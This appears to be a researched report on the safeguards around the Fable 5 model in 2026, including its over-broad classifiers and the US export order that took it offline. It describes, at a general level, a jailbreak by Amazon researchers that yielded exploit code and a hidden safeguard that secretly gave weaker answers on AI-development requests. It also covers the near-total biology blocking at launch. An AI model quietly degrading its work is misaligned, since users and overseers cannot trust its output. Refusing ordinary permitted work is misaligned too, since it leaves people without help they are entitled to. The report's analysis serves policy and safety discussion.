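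According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable's classifiers cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The API, by default, blocks the request and returns a reason, and the customer must either write code to try another model or switch on automatic fallback. A start-up that had built a product on Fable and did neither would have passed the refusals on to its own users.

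Falling back to a weaker model hurts an honest user less than a refusal does, but in cybersecurity the difference between the models is large. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, with safeguards off, on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the 16 stages towards a working attack, and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Moving users to Opus removes about half of this ability, both for attackers and for testers whose clients have asked for the attack.

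Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, a practice that *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Its classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for security flaws. It also blocks requests that are probably innocent but have a small chance of being harmful. The margin catches more of the harmful requests near the boundary. It also weakens jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier usually unlocks only requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

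The filters did well in tests. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts on the Chrome flaws, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model had usually done some work first. In over 1,000 hours of testing, a public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to prevent them completely.

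### An example with a million requests

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and the developer can choose between two filters. The narrower one catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones. The wider one catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 10%.

| Filter | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious share of everything blocked |
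|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Wider | 999 | 1 | 99,900 | 1.0% |

Widening the filter stops 9 more attacks and blocks 49,950 more harmless requests, or 5,550 for each extra attack stopped. Even with the narrower filter, about 98% of blocked requests are harmless, because malicious requests are so rare.

Whether 5,550 is too many depends on what each block costs the user. If a weaker model gives an answer that is nearly as good and the user loses 50 cents' worth of time, the wider filter is worth having when it prevents more than $2,775 of harm per extra attack stopped. If the user gets no answer and loses $20, the figure rises to $111,000. A break-in at a hospital could easily cost more than either amount, but many malicious requests would never cause any damage.

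The average also doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose 5% of the harmless requests concern biology, and a filter blocks all of these and nothing else. Its false-positive rate is 5%, the same as the narrower filter's, but biologists can't use the model for biology at all, while other users are unaffected. The blocking at Fable's launch was closer to this than to an even spread across users.

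### What the published rates count

Anthropic has published several rates for Fable's safeguards. They have different denominators, and the later ones measure a change from an earlier version.

| Figure | What it counts | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly | June |
| About 0.03% | Traffic that the hidden limit on AI development would affect | June |
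| Less than 0.1% | Organisations in which that traffic was concentrated | June |
| About 85% fewer | Fallbacks on biology requests after an update | August |
| About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in the programming tool Claude Code, compared with Fable 5 | September |
| About 55% fewer | Blocks of all kinds in early testing of Fable 5.2, compared with 5.1 | November |

The first figure measures the share of sessions, not requests, and it includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If 4% of sessions contained one flagged request each, and an average session had 20 requests, the filters would have flagged 0.2% of requests. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* misstates the figure, since the 5% covers every trigger, not just greetings.

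The 0.03% estimate covers only one safeguard, whose effects were not spread evenly across customers. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and used Claude as much as the average customer, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. They probably used Claude more than average, which would lower that share.

### Complaints from users

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist who asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch was moved to Opus 4.8. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. AIChief's *Claude Fable Dodges the Powerhouse of the Cell* summarises similar tests by The Verge. Anthropic replied that the biology filters were intentionally "overly conservative". A researcher who builds language models for genomics commented on a blog post that they wouldn't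 even try to use Fable.

The biologists' complaints were accurate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer confident that this was enough, because Mythos 5 could do difficult laboratory design work and well-resourced groups might disguise a weapons project as ordinary research. The two can look alike in biology. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for instance, came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

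Until September, Fable's filters blocked searches for vulnerabilities, a task that small firms particularly need. Anthropic sent customers who needed it to Opus 4.8. Programmers had more trouble from July, when Anthropic added a stricter classifier after a US government order had taken both models offline. Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag routine coding and debugging more often.

These reports can't show how common the mistakes were, because people post about strange refusals but not about ordinary answers. Some blocks also caused little disruption. One user, who was moved to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, said Opus did the work so well that they knew about the switch only from the notice.

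Independent tests provide more systematic evidence. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 should have answered many of the blocked questions correctly, so the test probably counted them as wrong. On a test of longer professional tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and Opus passed 17.6% of those diverted to it, for a total of 22.0%, which implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. A customer deciding whether to pay for Fable would learn little from a score that leaves the filters out, and a score that includes them goes out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

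The best defence of the wide filters is that they allowed an earlier release. Anthropic estimates that refining the biology classifier first would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists would have had to use an older model in the meantime anyway, so the early launch did not leave them much worse off, and it gave lawyers, programmers and physicists the new model sooner. This argument holds only if the wide filter is temporary, and a developer already earning money from a model has less reason to spend time on the minority of users the filter excludes.

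### The hidden limit on building language models

A fourth safeguard appeared in the system card but not in the launch announcement. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the software that prepares training data, linking thousands of processors for one training run, or designing AI chips. Fable would give weaker help with these requests without telling the user, instead of handing them over to Opus. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original passage, which lists three methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and adding a small set of retrained weights.

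Anthropic gave two reasons in the card. It worried that Fable would speed up other developers building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this danger was. It also noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would enforce that ban against the people most willing to ignore a contract.

Neither reason explains the secrecy. The essay suggests it may have been meant to hinder attackers, who often refine a jailbreak by checking whether each attempt gets blocked. A model that quietly does a worse job gives them no such signal. But the essay then asks why Anthropic did not hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, where a jailbreak could do more immediate damage. Anthropic later explained the secrecy mostly in terms of speed. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could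 Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. This partly answers the essay's question, since Anthropic had already been running visible classifiers in the other fields.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the policy "shockingly hostile". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models at a non-profit, called it "appalling". He argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is misaligned by definition. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it hadn't built a classifier for AI research as well. The difference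 made him suspect that the company was protecting its market position.

The strongest objection is that hiding the limit harmed far more people than the limit itself did. Anyone doing machine-learning research who got a poor answer had to wonder whether it was deliberate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who could not tell whether their work would trigger the limit and were reluctant to use Fable at all. Users also could not report mistakes they couldn't see, so Anthropic would have lost the complaints that had helped it improve earlier classifiers. Outsiders could not have confirmed that false positives were as rare as Anthropic expected, or noticed if the limit later grew.

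A large laboratory could have coped with the secrecy more easily than a student. It could have run the same task on several models and compared the results, or tested Fable repeatedly to find what triggered the limit. One reader of the essay thought Chinese laboratories would work this out within hours. Another doubted it, because outsiders had never seen the model's unrestricted work on AI research and so had no baseline.

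Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. It told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also reported this. Anthropic would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other fields, and give API customers a reason for each refusal.

Fable still would not help build a frontier language model, and the visible filter was likely to catch more harmless requests than the hidden one because it had to withstand probing. A reader of Lambert's blog complained that a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, had triggered it. Most researchers would probably still prefer the visible filter, even if it is wrong more often. They can rephrase a blocked question or switch to another model in minutes,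 whereas an undetected bad answer could spoil weeks of experiments.

Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert asked for a programme that would give academics and non-profit researchers the model without these safeguards. He thought Anthropic could check who they were, as it does for security testers.

### Three different motives

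Anthropic's safeguards serve at least three purposes, and the case for each has to stand by itself.

Preventing misuse is the clearest motive for the cybersecurity and biology filters. Anthropic lifts them for people who can show a legitimate reason, which it would not do if it only wanted to keep customers away from those fields.

The stated motive for the limit on building language models is to slow AI research done by AI. If a model can help create a better model, which then does the same, abilities may improve faster than anyone can make them safe. The system card gives only modest support for treating this worry as urgent. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and that progress remained on the expected trend. The company had also used Mythos 5 extensively in its own work, so the limit slowed its competitors but not Anthropic. That makes sense as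 a safety policy if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. But as described, the classifier screens requests by subject, regardless of whether the person asking has good safeguards.

**A wish to hinder rivals** would lead to the same restriction, and the contract shows that Anthropic wants this protection regardless of the safety argument. Its consumer terms forbid customers to use Claude "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services", and the clause also mentions training AI or machine-learning models. The essay on silent safeguards calls this absurdly broad, because a strict reading could cover almost any AI research. Many companies would understandably object to a rival using their product to replace it. The complaint is that Anthropic presented the restriction as a safety measure when its motives may well have been partly commercial.

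An access programme for AI researchers would help distinguish between the last two motives. If Anthropic is concerned about careless developers, it could exempt a university group that studies how models fail, or a company whose safeguards an outside auditor had approved. By September it had access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but its announcement of Fable 5.1 described none for AI research.

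A rival that trains on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, gets some of Claude's abilities cheaply. The rival might release them without safeguards, which is Anthropic's stated reason for a filter, but it also gets a product that competes with Claude. Lambert suspected that the Chinese laboratories Anthropic accuses use tricks to expose the model's private reasoning. He wrote that he would have little sympathy for the American companies if the laboratories were only paying for answers and training on them.

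The no-compete clause is hardest on small developers who obey it. Suppose a four-person firm wants a cheap model to answer questions about tax software, and plans to train it on 50,000 of Claude's answers. The firm might reasonably fear that this breaks the consumer terms, and it can't afford a lawyer to argue otherwise. A large competitor can pay people to write the training examples, and a dishonest firm can ignore the clause until a filter or an account ban stops it. The small firm can still train on answers from an open-weight model whose licence allows it, so a ban on using closed models this way makes open ones more valuable to small developers.

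### What changed by November

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter first. It rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. From August, Fable could explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

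Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that customers could now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop attacks that exploit them. The Opus models also continued to handle penetration testing and searches of compiled programs without the source code. Part of the 60% fall in cybersecurity interventions therefore came from allowing work that Anthropic had previously chosen to block. The rest came from better recognition of harmless requests.

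The same release made distillation harder. Customers who opened API accounts from that day on could not edit Claude's earlier messages in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning, because distillers had used such edits to extract the reasoning. Existing accounts kept the ability until the next model. Anthropic expected the change to affect only a few custom products, but a new start-up building one had to work around it immediately, while its established competitors had more time.

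Anthropic also relaxed its data retention rule. It had required all Fable 5 customers, including businesses that normally had nothing stored, to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread over many requests. In September it let eligible companies use Fable without retention until they could keep the data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic had designed that system with more than 100 customers and offered it to enterprises. A small clinic or law firm that did not qualify would have to accept the 30-day retention or use an older model.

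With Fable 5.2, released in November, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% compared with 5.1, according to Help Net Security. If the successive reductions compound, biology blocks fell to about 9% of their launch level and cybersecurity blocks to about 16% of their pre-September level. The true figures could differ because Anthropic measured different things at different times. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as those in 5.1. If so, most of the blocks in June came from imprecise classifiers rather than a lasting conflict between safety and usefulness. That conflict remains for professional biologists, because Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research and passes it to Opus 5.

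## The June 2026 US order that took two Claude models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop giving foreign nationals access without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models and explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department acted under its separate power to control exports. It withdrew the restriction on 30 June.

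### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order of 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The test includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help officials choose those partners. The section on the framework states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model.

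The White House had considered stricter drafts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, one that Trump abandoned in May allowed 90 days, and an earlier one would reportedly have made the review compulsory. Even the voluntary version puts some pressure on developers. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage for government contracts or trusted-partner status. The lawyers also advised developers to consider which staff would need security clearances. A start-up is less likely to have these than a large government supplier.

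The order does offer something to small organisations that use AI, by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, which could help with the backlog of repairs that Project Glasswing exposed.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified test keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But the secrecy also keeps smaller companies and academics from finding out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. A developer can ask about its own model, but by then it may have spent most of its money on training.

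The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline, but did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials briefed invited companies on 4 August. People who knew about those meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it excludes open models and will probably also exclude many companies with less advanced systems. During a review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access.

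Exclusion spares small and open-weight developers a month's delay, but it also raised concerns. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Semafor reports a concern that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

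In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenched the largest laboratories (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The White House had still not released it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Later that month, the administration added a one-page accord with six large companies, which agreed to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The accord is also voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which Trump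 announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Nineteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy seen by Bloomberg, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

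Anthropic cut off Americans, which the letter did not require, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone in Anthropic's supported markets | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Organisations on a government list, including their foreign staff |
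| 1 July | Users worldwide | A set of US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for the rest |

The first easing of the order favoured established partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which removed the licence requirement for the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Everyone else still needed a licence. A foreign engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 before an unlisted American start-up could use even the filtered version of the model.

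Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls four days later, after his department reassessed the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safeguard classifier.

### The evidence behind the order

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They reported that the model identified several software flaws and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon was a partner in Glasswing and sold access to Claude through its cloud service, so it was not simply a rival trying to discredit the model.

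Anthropic says it tested other models and that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, found the same flaws. It says every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and the order could not have kept the ability from China.

These results come from Anthropic, whose product the government had restricted, and outsiders cannot check them without the Amazon report. They also cover only the examples in that report. Fable is Mythos with more filters, so a weakness in the filters might have given ordinary customers some of the abilities that Anthropic reserved for Glasswing partners. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities, but officials may not have known that on 12 June.

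The government has said little in defence of the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who leads the export-control agency BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He was responding to a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and he would not confirm or deny it. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the department's assessments of frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He gave the committee no technical findings.

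Anthropic also says that researchers from the same centre tested both its old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when it issued the order.

Another dispute makes the government's motives harder to judge. The Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Before the June directive, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned when discussing the executive order that the government could use such powers against companies it was in conflict with. Nothing public shows that the dispute influenced the decision about Fable, but the government could have made that suspicion easier to dismiss by publishing its technical case.

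On the public evidence, the order was too restrictive. In Anderljung and Hazell's method, a shutdown has a targetedness of 1 at best, because it stops all legitimate use as well as all misuse, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from misuse exceeds the entire value of the model. The case for a shutdown is even weaker if attackers can switch to another model. However, a brief shutdown can be a reasonable precaution while officials find out how serious a problem is, and Commerce could easily reverse this one.

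### A new classifier and a scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and expects the remaining cases to reveal too little to help an attacker. It did not say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags, so outsiders cannot weigh those errors against the added protection.

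If Anthropic's tests were accurate, attackers could get the same help elsewhere, so the extra refusals probably had little benefit. In that case, programmers were putting up with them mainly so that the government would let the model return. In September Anthropic let Fable 5.1 customers search for software flaws, which was much of what had alarmed officials in June.

Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get an initial level. The assessor can then raise the level, but not lower it, for reasons the scores miss, such as a problem that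 would take a long time to fix.

The last column of the table applies the draft to Amazon's finding, using Anthropic's account of it.

| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | Zero, because weaker models produced the same results |
| Breadth | The technique works on more targets and kinds of attack | Low but above zero, because the model found several flaws |
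| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill | Uncertain, because the model produced exploit code for only one flaw |
| Discoverability | Other people can obtain the technique more easily | Zero while the technique was confidential, and higher if it spread |

A zero for capability gain ends the assessment, so the finding would be CJS-0 whatever its other scores. The rating therefore depends on Anthropic's comparison with other models. If Fable had found the flaws much more reliably than the other models did, for example, an assessor might give a point for capability gain, and the other three axes would then count.

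Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero now because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This is sensible for judging a single jailbreak, but it has the same moving baseline as other tests of marginal risk. A jailbreak becomes less serious on the scale whenever a rival releases a model that can do the same thing, even if that release was a mistake. Developers would also be judging their own failures, so they would benefit from choosing a generous comparison. An outside assessor could choose the comparison models instead. A small developer should be able to afford this part of the process, since rerunning a narrow finding on several models should not cost much.

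The scale might have helped Anthropic and the Commerce Department identify what they disagreed about, but governments would still have to decide how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a transaction. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The abandoned 2025 rule had covered model weights but not use through an API.

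The letter restricted foreign nationals from every country, but the regulation it cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis doubtful for another reason. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users never get the weights or the code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

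Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. The essay replies that experts can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the existing rule on releases to foreign persons excludes that version. Commerce's argument is stronger for a laboratory sending millions of prompts than for an accountant asking Fable to check a spreadsheet.

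The 2025 rule would have created a formal category for controlled model weights, giving the government a firmer basis for restricting the weights themselves.

### Start-ups, foreign firms and foreign staff

Most of the published evidence about the order's effects is legal advice and doesn't measure losses. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every product and internal tool that sent requests to the two models, and to check whether foreign employees or contractors could use the models indirectly. A start-up whose software automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model could have been affected without choosing Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes uncertainty throughout the cloud-computing and AI industry.

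The losses were probably limited because Opus 4.8 was still running and few companies could have come to depend on Fable in the three days since its release. A similar order against a model that customers had used for a year would have done far more damage.

At least one company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government. It filed suit on 23 June, arguing in part that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which US sanctions law protects from some controls. The government withdrew the restriction a week later. Even without legal fees, that would have been a long wait for a small firm that had lost an essential supplier.

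Foreign staff had no comparable alternative inside Anthropic. Those in the United States without citizenship or permanent residency lost access to the models their company had built, and waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back. A start-up complying with such an order would have to check the status of every employee, and perhaps every customer. A ten-person firm was unlikely to do that quickly if Anthropic could not.

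A single supplier decision can affect many people. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists a partnership with the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services among its related announcements. The partnership involves giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. An order covering all Claude models would have affected the whole project, but this one left the older models available. European customers were in the same position because the letter made no exception for allies.

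Allied governments learned little more from the August framework. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners. By then, Fortune was running an article on threats to Europe's AI sovereignty and whether the French developer Mistral could address them. The article is a sign of public concern, but it doesn't show how European governments responded to the order. The concern is reasonable, because an American official had just taken a product away from European customers without giving them notice or a way to object.

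A small developer would also find it hard to resolve such a dispute the way Anthropic did. Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks, negotiated with several agencies, and promised the government earlier access to its models, dedicated research teams and a significant amount of computing power. It also had older models to sell in the meantime. A start-up with only one model would have lost all its sales for 19 days, or about 5% of a year's revenue if sales were spread evenly, and might have had nothing comparable to offer the government.

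### The process Anthropic wanted

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that if every developer had to recall a model because of one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but no developer has shown that it can prevent every jailbreak.

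The June order met few of these conditions. Commerce sent it as a confidential letter, which became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The order restricted one company while models that reportedly had the same ability stayed on sale. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and the letter did not include details of the security concern.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick questions that roughly outline a better procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked what tests the department had relied on, whether it had tested all models against the same standard, and whether it had given the developer a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who would decide when to restore access, by what criteria and how quickly. A statute could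 require the government to answer such questions in writing whenever it blocks a model.

Kessler defended the quicker method before the House committee. He said that "is informed" letters, unlike export licences, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and he doubted that more regulation meant more national security. Speed matters if a jailbreak is helping someone attack a power grid, but a statute could allow an emergency suspension of a few days, after which the government would have to give its reasons and let an independent body test the model.

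One advantage of the voluntary framework over the June order is that problems can be found before customers rely on a model. But it is less transparent than the process Anthropic described, and participation may not be entirely voluntary. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. The executive order's promise not to create a licence has little value to a developer that expects an export restriction if it refuses a review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

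The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. It also recommends that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. A small water company or security firm could then see whether it qualified without contacts in Washington. Adding an outside assessor would take time and money, but these centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

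They may be needed, because the government's own testing centre is small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre Kessler had cited, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more money.

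## Open Chinese models and the 2026 dispute over restricting them

While Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, customers could download GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that nobody could switch off. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, had just released it. In July, Zhipu's competitor Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Both models cost less to use than the leading American ones. American officials and legislators had worried about Chinese open models before June, and by November they had proposed several ways to limit the use of these models. China was meanwhile drafting export rules that could keep its best models in the country.

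### What the models cost to run

GLM-5.2 performed nearly as well as the top Anthropic and OpenAI models on several benchmarks, according to an AFP story in Dawn. Companies can download the model for free, fine-tune it and run it on their own servers. Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion parameters. Licences are getting stricter, but mainly for big customers. New Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China.

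The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses developers' advertised prices to compare the costs of pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time.

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

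DeepSeek's model was about 45 times cheaper than its counterpart, but GLM-5.2 was about two and a half times cheaper. Claims that Chinese models cost a thirtieth as much are usually based on prices per token, which can mislead if the cheaper model needs more tokens for the same task.

Running a model privately is much more expensive for a small firm. The table shows an estimate of how many processors are needed to hold each model's weights, assuming one byte per parameter, 80 gigabytes of memory per processor and a price of $25,000 each. Beam is an American open model from the start-up Reflection AI. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) gives its size. Apertus is a public Swiss model.

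| Model | Parameters | Processors to hold the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | At least 2 trillion | At least 25 | $625,000 |
| Beam | 501 billion | 7 | $175,000 |
| Apertus, largest version | 70 billion | 1 | $25,000 |

These are minimums, because a working service also needs memory for the text it is processing. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3. Buying 64 would cost $1.6 million, and renting them would cost about $92,000 a month at an assumed $2 an hour each. For $92,000, a firm could instead buy 2,000 runs of GLM-5.2 through Zhipu's API, at AISI's estimate of $46 for a run of 100 million tokens.

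Most small firms would therefore rent an open model from a hosting company. Airbnb runs its Chinese models this way, through American providers, which keeps its data away from the models' developers. The hosting company could still close the firm's account, but another host can offer the same weights. A firm that needs to keep everything on its own machines will usually need a smaller model. In *What comes next with open models*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert suggests models around the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a good balance of price and performance.

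### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combined results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model and measured the lag as the time since the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better.

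The test for "significantly better" favours the open model. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required a higher central score instead, the average lag would have been six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter version works. It scored 151.6, higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November (153.5). Counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release, K2.6 was about five months behind when Moonshot released it on 20 April, and more than six by the end of May.

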